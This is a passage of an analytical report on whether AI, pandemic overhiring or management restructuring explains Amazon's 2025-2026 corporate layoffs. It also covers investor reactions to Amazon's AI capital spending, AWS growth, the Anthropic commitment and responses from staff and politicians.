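A tool has replaced workers if it already does the work they did. Evidence of this would include the volume of work before and after the cut, the number of people doing it, and the date Amazon introduced the tool. For example, it would be replacement if customer-service enquiries held steady, software resolved a growing share of them, and Amazon then dismissed the staff who used to answer them.

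Anticipation means managers cut jobs because they expect AI to absorb the work. The cut comes before the saving, so the signs are heavier workloads for the remaining staff, staffing targets based on forecast gains and, where the forecast was wrong, quiet rehiring. *Amazon slashes another 16,000 jobs* (Nickelsburg, 2026) offers some evidence of this at Amazon. Two senior employees said managers expected them to use AI to cover the extra work when their teams shrank. They also said managers used a dashboard to track how often staff used the tools, and the two employees expected usage to count in performance reviews. Amazon denied that its leadership tells managers to include AI use in evaluations, but it is not reported to have denied the dashboard or the expectation about workloads. Two anonymous employees cannot represent a corporate workforce of 350,000, but their account describes anticipation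 rather than replacement, because they say the teams shrank first and AI was then expected to fill the gap.

Reallocation means Amazon cuts jobs in one area to hire for or invest in AI products. Transfers and vacancies that matched the cuts would show it. Galetti described reallocation when she referred to shifting resources to the biggest bets, but she did not name the bets.

The remaining possibility is that AI is a more acceptable-sounding excuse for ordinary cuts. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas advises companies on layoffs, told Nickelsburg that technology companies were under pressure to show that they had replaced some work with technology, but that it was much less clear whether they had. The best proof would be internal documents giving another reason for the cuts. Without them, it helps to know whether Amazon made similar cuts before the AI tools existed.

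Fortune (2022) reported that Amazon planned to lay off around 10,000 people in its devices, retail and human resources divisions, and that Jassy defended the decision at a conference on 30 November 2022 by saying Amazon needed to "streamline our costs". OpenAI released ChatGPT on the same day. The cuts of 7 October 2026 fell mainly on retail again, and those of 1 December on retail and human resources. Reasons other than AI were evidently enough to cause cuts in these divisions in 2022, and they may have been enough again in 2026, though AI could have contributed.

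However, the theory that Amazon used AI as a cover for the layoffs does not fit its public statements well. A company using AI as an excuse would probably mention it, but Amazon's chief executive told investors that AI was not the cause. He had a reason to credit AI, because investors like to hear about efficiency. But he also had a reason to play it down, because employees and politicians do not like to hear that software took people's jobs, so "culture" may itself be the more comfortable explanation.

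### Customer service and recruiting

If AI has replaced anyone at Amazon, customer-service staff are among the most likely. In his April 2025 letter to shareholders, Jassy put customer service first among the early uses of AI to raise productivity and avoid costs, and wrote that such uses were saving companies a lot of money. AWS sells a call-centre product, Amazon Connect, and Jassy told investors in October 2025 that AI had handled 12 billion minutes of customer interactions on it in a year. That is 200 million hours, or about as many as 100,000 people work in a year. Many of those minutes may have involved simple menus or questions that no person would otherwise have answered, but the technology was in use on a large scale a year before the Stores cuts.

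The link to the people who lost their jobs is missing. Customer service and retail engineering were among the teams that lost jobs in October 2026, according to Bishop. But neither that report nor the one in Deccan Chronicle establishes whether the customer-service employees answered customers themselves or planned, trained and supervised those who did. The distinction matters because the cuts were to white-collar jobs. A chatbot that resolves refund requests directly replaces workers who answer customers, but it affects their managers only if the operation they manage gets smaller.

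It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI replaced these workers. Amazon could settle the question by publishing how many enquiries its staff and its software each resolved before and after October 2026.

It is less clear whether AI replaced recruiters. They lost an unusual number of jobs in the October 2025 round, and human resources was cut again in December 2026. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* notes that AWS now sells agents that can do part of a recruiter's job. Separating the effect of these agents from that of slower hiring would require knowing how many hires each recruiter handled. If that number stayed flat while the recruiting team shrank, slower hiring would be the better explanation.

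### What Amazon says about AI and its engineers

Software engineers were the largest group laid off in both big rounds in Washington state, and Amazon's strongest claims for AI are about their work.

In August 2024 Jassy wrote that Amazon's coding assistant had cut the time needed to upgrade an application to a newer version of Java, a programming language, from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years and said that Amazon had upgraded more than half of its Java systems in under six months. Doing the same work by hand in that time would have taken at least 9,000 full-time developers, and Amazon would never have assigned that many. Teams postpone such upgrades, so most of the time saved was probably on work that would otherwise not have been done for years. The tool benefited Amazon, but it didn't leave 4,500 developers without work.

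Jassy said in October 2025 that AWS customers had saved 700,000 hours during the year by using Transform, an AWS agent that moves old software to newer systems. He equated this to 335 developer-years. Amazon's internal figure is 13 times as large, but the two figures cover different tools and periods, and each depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

Jassy said on the venture capital firm a16z's podcast on 23 October 2026 that six engineers had taken 76 days to rebuild the core inference engine of Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, according to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026). An inference engine is the software that runs a trained model to answer requests. Jassy said the job would once have taken 40 people a year. Six people working for 76 days is about 1.25 person-years, so his claim implies a 32-fold gain in productivity.

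Even if Jassy's comparison is generous, a gain of that kind on an important product is hard to dismiss. But it is one project, and he had good reason to pick a successful one. The engineers were rebuilding an existing product, so they knew what the result had to do, and Amazon may have chosen six of its best people. An average across thousands of engineers would be lower. None of these figures measures how much more the typical Amazon engineer produces in a year, or how error rates changed.

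A productivity gain does not have to end in layoffs. If an engineer can produce twice as much, a company can keep half its engineers or build twice as many things, and AWS had more demand than it could meet throughout 2026. Jassy nonetheless said on the podcast that the number of people doing traditional jobs inside large companies was bound to keep falling. That is firmer than "not right now", and he said it two weeks after Amazon had cut retail engineers, among others, and Bezos had blamed the pandemic. Because of the Bedrock example, the claim that AI was replacing some engineers is much more believable for late 2026 than it was in October 2025. But the example is little evidence about the 30,000 jobs in the two large rounds, which Amazon had cut by the end of January.

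### Cutting AI staff while hiring for AI

In July 2026, Amazon raised its capital budget for AI while cutting jobs in its artificial general intelligence group. Those cuts make it harder to attribute all of Amazon's layoffs to a single decision about AI.

Tilo (2026), in *Amazon lays off staff in artificial general intelligence unit*, reported that Amazon said it was narrowing its focus. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026) described reports that Amazon was phasing out several of its own AI models and reorganising teams. If so, Amazon was reallocating resources within AI rather than towards it, and people who prepare data for a model lose their work when the company stops developing that model. Amazon also had large stakes in outside developers whose models it could offer, so it could spend more on AI overall while employing fewer people to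 build its own.

AI may have replaced some of the workers. At least some of the affected staff worked in AGI data services, and AI models can now generate, sort and check training data, but no report connects that ability to the July cuts.

Amazon's hiring also fits reallocation better than replacement by AI. In August, its AI agents organisation was inviting former employees back, including some Amazon had laid off. If AI had taken over their work, Amazon would probably not need to rehire them for similar posts. It would need them if it had cut one team and then found that another lacked the same skills, or if it had cut too many jobs.

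Amazon planned to take on 11,000 interns and junior staff during 2026, according to *They come in with an energy and excitement* (Hale, June 2026). Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told Platformer that junior employees were as necessary as ever. These hires do not offset most of the 16,000 cuts announced in January, because interns stay for a few months and the report does not separate them from permanent hires. But entry-level programming is the work that AI tools do best, and a company that had already automated it would have little reason to recruit so many beginners.

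### What labour-market studies add

In three studies from 2025, economists looked for the effect of AI on jobs across whole economies, and their findings seem to conflict.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). The records covered 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to July 2025. The economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could perform, then compared workers of different ages. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, even after they accounted for shocks that hit a whole company at once. Employment of software developers that age was nearly 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

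In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on their users' earnings or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but the data ruled out average changes in earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent.

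Both results can be right. The Danish study covers chatbots in 2023 and 2024 and measures what happened to workers of all ages who used them. The American study extends later and includes the effect on young people who never got a job. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025), makes that explanation more likely. It tracks 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and identifies the firms that had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into their operations. After these firms adopted it, their junior employment fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not show the same decline. The fall came mainly from slower hiring rather than more departures.

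On that evidence, the usual early sign that AI is replacing people is that employers advertise fewer jobs, rather than that they lay off staff. In 2025 and 2026, Amazon did almost the opposite of what the two American studies describe, dismissing many experienced staff and managers while continuing to recruit beginners.

These findings are limited as evidence about Amazon. The relative decline is an average across millions of workers, and AI could have affected jobs at Amazon much more than that, since the company builds AI tools and presses its engineers to use them. An average also cannot show what caused a particular layoff. All the data end before the first large round of cuts in October 2025. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the small effects found in Denmark, in particular, may be out of date.

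### How well pandemic overhiring explains the cuts

The rival explanation deserves the same treatment. Amazon did hire at an astonishing rate. At one point early in the pandemic it was adding as many as 1,400 people a day, according to Fortune's 2022 report. Fortune's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (2025) gives a total of 798,000 employees in December 2019, and Amazon's annual reports supply the rest:

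| End of year | Employees | Sales in the year | Sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 798,000 | $281 billion | $352,000 |
| 2020 | 1,298,000 | $386 billion | $297,000 |
| 2021 | 1,608,000 | $470 billion | $292,000 |
| 2022 | 1,541,000 | $514 billion | $334,000 |
| 2023 | 1,525,000 | $575 billion | $377,000 |
| 2024 | 1,556,000 | $638 billion | $410,000 |
| 2025 | 1,576,000 | $717 billion | $455,000 |

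Nickelsburg reported that Amazon's workforce roughly doubled in five years, but the doubling happened in the first two, and the workforce has been slightly below its 2021 peak ever since. 凤凰网 correctly puts the growth from 2020 to 2025 at about 21 per cent, but that count starts after Amazon had already added half a million people.

The last column supports Bezos's account of the early years. Sales per employee fell by 17 per cent between 2019 and 2021, as one would expect if Amazon hired faster than it needed to. By 2023 the figure had passed its 2019 level, and by 2025 it was 29 per cent above it. Inflation explains part of that recovery, as does the growth of AWS and advertising, which bring in a lot of revenue with relatively few people. Still, by this crude measure, Amazon as a whole had absorbed its surplus staff well before it announced the 14,000 job cuts.

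The measure has a serious weakness because most of those employees work in warehouses and delivery, while the layoffs hit offices. Amazon could have had too many product managers even if it had the right number of drivers. Bezos's account of the corporate layoffs is hard to test because Amazon does not publish a yearly count of corporate staff. Outsiders cannot check how many it added during the pandemic or how many of them remained in 2025.

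Timing is a bigger problem for the pandemic overhiring explanation. Amazon cut 27,000 corporate jobs in 2022 and 2023, when the overhiring was recent. If the same overhiring also explains 30,000 cuts in 2025 and 2026, the earlier rounds removed less than half of the surplus and Amazon waited two years to deal with the rest. Alternatively, Amazon may have overhired again after the earlier rounds, when the pandemic hiring was over. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) favours a slow correction, describing a "hiring hangover" across technology companies that had continued since 2023. A correction that long is believable for the October 2025 round but less so for each later one, and by December 2026 five years had passed since Amazon's headcount peaked.

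Some individual cases do fit this explanation. Matt McLain joined Amazon in 2020 to predict how many workers it would need as it grew, and lost his job in October 2025. Amazon had much less need for such forecasts once its headcount stopped growing.

Jassy's explanation about layers partly resolves the difficulty with timing, because a hierarchy can outlast the hiring that produced it. In a January 2026 interview with The Information, which Nickelsburg quotes, he said that companies that add many people quickly almost always end up with "a lot of different layers and managers", and he complained of meetings held to prepare for other meetings. He had been working on this since September 2024, when he told each senior leader's organisation to raise its ratio of ordinary staff to managers by at least 15 per cent within about six months. He gave that instruction a year before the first large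 round of layoffs, so he did not invent the explanation to justify them.

Removing layers of management explains only some of the cuts. Fortune reported that the October 2025 cuts mostly affected middle managers, and the January list for Washington included many managers in software and product teams. But more than a quarter of the Washington jobs cut in October belonged to software engineers, most of whom would normally not manage anyone. Cutting those engineers does not remove a layer of management, so there must be another reason, such as a cancelled project, a smaller team or an expectation that the remaining engineers would do more with AI. Amazon has not given one.

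## How investors, employees and commentators responded

Amazon published quarterly results five times between October 2025 and October 2026, each time within about two months of a round of layoffs.

| Results | Share price the next day | Capital spending forecast | Most recent layoffs | AWS growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | +10.5% (late morning) | About $125 billion for 2025, more in 2026 | 14,000, two days earlier | 20% |
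| 5 February 2026 | −5.6% | About $200 billion for 2026 | 16,000, eight days earlier | 24% |
| 29 April 2026 | +0.8% | Unchanged | At least 100 in robotics, eight weeks earlier | 28% |
| 30 July 2026 | +15.3% | Raised to about $220 billion | AGI group, eight days earlier | 37% |
| 29 October 2026 | −1.4% | Unchanged, "significantly" more in 2027 | No more than 250 in devices, one day earlier | 39% |

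Horner (2025) reported the first price in *Post-Earnings Record Draw Bulls to Amazon.com Stock* while the market was still open. The other four are closing prices.

Amazon's shares initially fell 5 per cent in after-hours trading on 29 October 2026, according to Herrera. ABC News put the fall at more than 6 per cent, and Bishop (2026), in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*, put it at more than 7 per cent. The shares opened about 4.4 per cent down the next morning, according to AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens and drowns out strength elsewhere* (2026), but recovered most of that loss during the day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026) gives a closing loss of 1.41 per cent, compared with 1.82 per cent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 2.86 per cent for the technology-heavy Nasdaq.

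### What the share price responded to

AWS grew faster in each set of results, but the share price rose after some and fell after others. Investors respond to how the news differs from what they expected, as the spending forecasts of February and July show.

In February, Amazon said it would spend $200 billion in 2026, a third more than the roughly $150 billion analysts had expected, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). Its shares fell 5.6 per cent on the wider market's best day since May, the Arab Times reported. In July, its new spending forecast was only 7 per cent above analysts' average estimate, and quarterly operating income was 15.6 per cent higher than they had expected. The shares rose 15.3 per cent. According to Choe's *Stocks finish wild month with Amazon rising, Apple sinking* (2026), analysts thought the results could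 mean that Amazon's investments in AI were paying off.

Meta's shares fell 8.7 per cent and Microsoft's 3.9 per cent on 30 April, after both companies had raised their spending forecasts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. stocks rally to the finish of their best month since 2020* (2026). Amazon, which had left its forecast unchanged, gained 0.8 per cent, about as much as the market. Investors seem to dislike spending increases unless better profits come with them.

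### Why these moves can't isolate the layoffs

The October 2025 jump is the one journalists most readily connected with job cuts. Fortune ran an Associated Press market report under a headline that ended "Wall Street is loving it anyway". But in the report itself, *Amazon laid off over 14,000 people this week*, Choe (2025) attributed the jump to Amazon's profit and the faster growth of its cloud business, and did not mention the layoffs.

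It is hard to find a layoff effect in these numbers, mainly because of timing. Amazon announced the 14,000 cuts on a Tuesday morning and its results after the market closed on Thursday. Investors had nearly three days to trade on the layoff news first, so Friday's jump was mostly a response to something else. Jassy did discuss the cuts on Thursday's call, but he denied that they were about money, which gave investors little reason to expect larger savings.

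The two large rounds of layoffs could have saved enough to affect Amazon's share price. At $250,000 a job, cutting 14,000 jobs saves $3.5 billion a year. If investors valued each dollar of yearly saving at $30, that would add $105 billion to Amazon's value, or about 4 per cent of the $2.4 trillion it was worth at the time. But both rounds came too close to other news to isolate their effect. The same calculation for 1,000 jobs gives 0.3 per cent, which is within the share price's ordinary daily movement. The Stores cuts of October 2026 were therefore too small to have a detectable effect.

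A better test would compare Amazon's shares with the market on the day investors first learned of each round of layoffs, though the results would still be hard to interpret. Reuters reported the first round a day before Amazon announced it, so some investors had already acted. The devices cuts of 28 October 2026 came just before Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 per cent over its own spending, which unsettled the whole technology sector.

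### The case for the spending

Jassy has argued to investors that customers want more computing than AWS can supply and will pay enough to justify the buildings and chips. In February, when Amazon first announced the $200 billion plan, he said he expected a "strong long-term return on invested capital" but did not give a number.

AWS revenue rose 39.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $46.0 billion, and growth had accelerated for six quarters in a row, according to 华尔街见闻. MarketBeat reported a backlog of $200 billion in September 2025. It reached $496 billion by June 2026 and $578 billion by the end of September. Jassy expects revenue to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and to pass $1 trillion a year in the next five to ten years.

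His trillion-dollar forecast covers a wide range of growth rates. AWS's annualized revenue was $184 billion in the third quarter, and two years of 40 per cent growth would bring that to about $361 billion. Reaching $1 trillion in five years would then require three more years at 40 per cent, while reaching it in ten would require only about 14 per cent a year for the remaining eight. The later date is much easier to believe, but if the company built for the earlier one and revenue reached $1 trillion only at the later one, a great deal of its equipment would sit idle.

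The backlog does not guarantee the 40 per cent forecast either. AWS brought in about $126 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if its revenue did not grow in the fourth quarter, 40 per cent growth in each of the next two years would bring in about $577 billion over 2027 and 2028. That is almost exactly the whole backlog, and many of those contracts run well beyond 2028. Much of the revenue Jassy is forecasting must therefore come from contracts not yet signed or from customers who pay as they go.

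Profit is better evidence than either forecast. AWS's quarterly operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). That is an increase of $25.6 billion at an annual rate. If AWS accounted for 68 per cent of Amazon's net purchases of property and equipment over those twelve months, the same as its share of additions in 2025, it invested about $143 billion. That is 18 cents of extra yearly operating income for each dollar invested.

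This is only a rough guide. Some of the extra income came from equipment Amazon had bought earlier, which makes the return look too high, but many of the new buildings had yet to open, which has the opposite effect. An investor who believes that servers bought over the next two years will earn about as much as those bought over the last two has good reason to support the plan.

### The case against it

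The investors who sold in October worried instead about how Amazon would fund its spending while it waited for those returns. Its free cash flow had swung to an outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months.

ABC Bourse's *Wall Street finit en forte baisse après les résultats d'Amazon et Intel* (2026) reported that investors were increasingly concerned about how technology companies would finance their expansion while interest rates were high and their older businesses might generate less cash. It quoted analysts at J. Safra Sarasin, a Swiss bank, who pointed out that companies had to borrow for a growing share of AI infrastructure just as inflation was pushing the US central bank towards higher rates. Amazon had borrowed easily until then, but the analysts were concerned about the cost of future borrowing.

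Advertising is the older business that matters most here, which brings in a lot of profit for little capital. Herrera reported that it grew 12 per cent in the third quarter, less than analysts expected. It had grown 26 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Gerut.

Part of that drop comes from the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's big summer sale, which moved in most large countries from the third quarter in 2025 to the second quarter in 2026. Merchants advertise heavily around the sale, so the move probably raised growth in the second quarter and lowered it in the third. Growth across the two quarters averaged about 19 per cent, a little below the 22 per cent Amazon had reported in February and a much smaller slowdown than in the headline figure.

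The longer-term threat to advertising is more serious. Amazon earns advertising revenue by showing ads to people as they shop, and an AI assistant that shops for its user doesn't look at ads. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its online store. AI may therefore reduce Amazon's advertising revenue while increasing its revenue elsewhere, and supporters of the spending usually count only the increase.

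### Anthropic as customer and investment

AWS also depends on a small number of AI companies, and more is publicly known about Anthropic than about the others. Herrera took several figures from the prospectus Anthropic published before it went public in November 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has promised up to $15 billion more.

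Critics call such deals circular, because Amazon gives money to a company that then uses it to buy Amazon's services, and growth of that kind would be worth little. The amounts don't support the strongest version of this complaint, because the $18 billion would pay for only 16 per cent of Anthropic's minimum commitment, and the full $33 billion for 30 per cent. At least 70 per cent has to come from Anthropic's own customers or other investors. 凤凰网 gives a much higher possible ceiling for Amazon's investment, $65 billion, but the prospectus is a better source, because a company is legally liable for errors in it.

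Spread evenly, Anthropic's commitment comes to $11 billion a year, about 6 per cent of AWS's current revenue. If Amazon counts all of it in the $578 billion backlog, it makes up as much as 19 per cent of the total, and adding OpenAI would raise the share further. A good part of the backlog growth that reassures investors therefore comes from companies that are themselves spending heavily in the hope of future profit.

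Anthropic has also committed to buy computing power from Amazon's rivals, including Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceXAI. Its commitments to all suppliers total at least $389.9 billion, of which AWS's share is only 28 per cent. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Amazon would be one of several suppliers seeking payment. Anthropic's stock market listing, which the Associated Press put at about $81 billion, makes that less likely in the near future.

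Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which is also its customer. If Anthropic did badly, Amazon could lose a buyer for its servers and some of the value of its stake at the same time. The stake has already distorted Amazon's profits. Net income fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

Jassy answers worries about concentration by predicting that no single AI developer will dominate. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that on the October call he predicted six to eight models would be able to handle at least 95 per cent of workloads within two to three years. AWS offers models from several developers, so it could profit whichever of them customers preferred. This is a good answer to the fear that AWS has backed the wrong developer, but it is less reassuring about the $110 billion. If six or more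 models are nearly interchangeable, their makers will have to compete on price, and Anthropic will find its minimum payments harder to afford.

### What analysts made of the job cuts

Very little of this argument concerns Amazon's staff. In *Amazon earnings preview*, Bishop (2026) reports that investors were looking for signals about 2027 spending ahead of the October 2026 results. On the July call, eight days after the cuts in the AGI group, analysts asked about data-centre capacity, chip sales, pricing and grocery delivery (Statementdog). Sapariya and colleagues reviewed analysts' forecasts in August and found that estimates of Amazon's 2026 operating income had risen by 5 per cent. They attributed the increase to AWS's growth and profitability, and did not discuss headcount.

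Two analysts did address the subject in October 2025. AlphaStreet's *Amazon.com, Inc (AMZN) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) lists Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI among the seven analysts on that month's call. In his question about headcount, he treated the cuts as a matter of efficiency and came close to the replacement reading, though he was asking about the future. Sky Canaves of eMarketer took the weaker form of the funding reading, that the cuts protect profit.

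Others mentioned the layoffs in passing. Horner put them at the end of a sentence about Amazon's sales forecast, then moved on to the more than 20 analysts who had raised their share price targets. Herrera reported the 2026 cuts well away from the explanation of why the shares had fallen.

This lack of interest is slightly odd, because the saving from the two large rounds of layoffs could explain nearly a third of the growth in Amazon's operating income over the year to the third quarter of 2026, excluding one-off charges. An analyst trying to judge how much of the higher profit came from AI would want to subtract that saving. But analysts value Amazon mainly on its growth over many years, and they expect AWS to keep growing, while a payroll saving happens only once.

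### Commentators, staff and politicians

People outside the financial world have been more willing to link the spending to the layoffs. An article on 凤凰网 fully accepts the view that the layoffs fund the spending. It also treats the timing of the October cuts, which came during an Amazon sale, as a sign that the company no longer minded when people saw it saving money. This is speculation about motive, since a company that wanted to hide layoffs might equally choose a day when reporters were busy covering discounts.

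Ziyauddin described the job cuts and the capital budget more vaguely, as parts of one push to streamline Amazon and speed up its work on AI. That could mean that the cuts helped pay for the spending, that Amazon was reallocating resources to AI, or that the two policies only happened at the same time.

Amazon's employees have mostly argued about AI replacing them. In late November 2025, a month after the first large round of layoffs, the staff group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees. They objected to the speed of Amazon's AI programme and warned of damage to democracy, jobs and the climate. They complained that Amazon was pressing them to use AI while investing in a future in which it could discard them more easily. They asked for non-managers to have a say in how Amazon uses AI, including in any layoffs related to it.

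The letter connects the investment with the jobs because its signatories feared what the data centres would make possible. It does not claim that the job cuts helped pay for them. The letter is weak evidence about the layoffs that had already happened, since most signatories would not have known why Amazon chose particular jobs. It is better evidence of what staff expected, and it is consistent with the account of the two senior employees who said that managers were relying on AI to cover the work of smaller teams.

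That same month, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. Such a law would help show whether AI caused Amazon's layoffs, which the company's public statements leave unclear, though companies would still have to decide for themselves which cuts AI had caused.

Politicians and residents have also objected to the data centres. D'Innocenzio reported in October 2026 that technology companies were responding to the backlash by offering more to the places that host the centres. Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years for education, job training, water and energy projects and other local needs. That is about $200 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of its 2026 capital budget.

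### Arguments about cause and about fairness

Much of the anger about the spending and the layoffs doesn't depend on whether one caused the other. Someone can accept that the layoffs paid for almost none of the data centres and still think it wrong for a company with $220 billion to spend, and the highest operating margin in its history, to dismiss 30,000 people. People who believe the cuts did fund the data centres may see nothing wrong with that, because they think a company should put its money where it will earn the most.

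When a headline uses the word "despite", it usually implies that the layoffs were unfair because Amazon could have afforded to keep these people. It could have, since keeping all 30,000 would have reduced its operating margin by about one percentage point. Whether it should have kept them depends on what an employer owes staff whose jobs it no longer wants. Many people would say it owes them notice, severance and help finding other work, which Amazon partly provided by giving them 90 days to search for another job within the company. Others would say that a profitable company should also seriously try to retrain them, particularly when it is hiring elsewhere, as Amazon was.

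Amazon has mainly disputed the claim that it cut jobs to fund its capital spending. Chain Drug Review's *Amazon’s retail and advertising power strong Q3 results* summarised Jassy's explanation for the layoffs as "cultural, not financial". In October 2026 he added that Amazon was able to finance its spending plan, which he called a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. If both statements are true, Amazon did not sacrifice staff to buy servers, but the complaint that the layoffs were unfair is harder to dismiss because Amazon can't argue that it needed the money.
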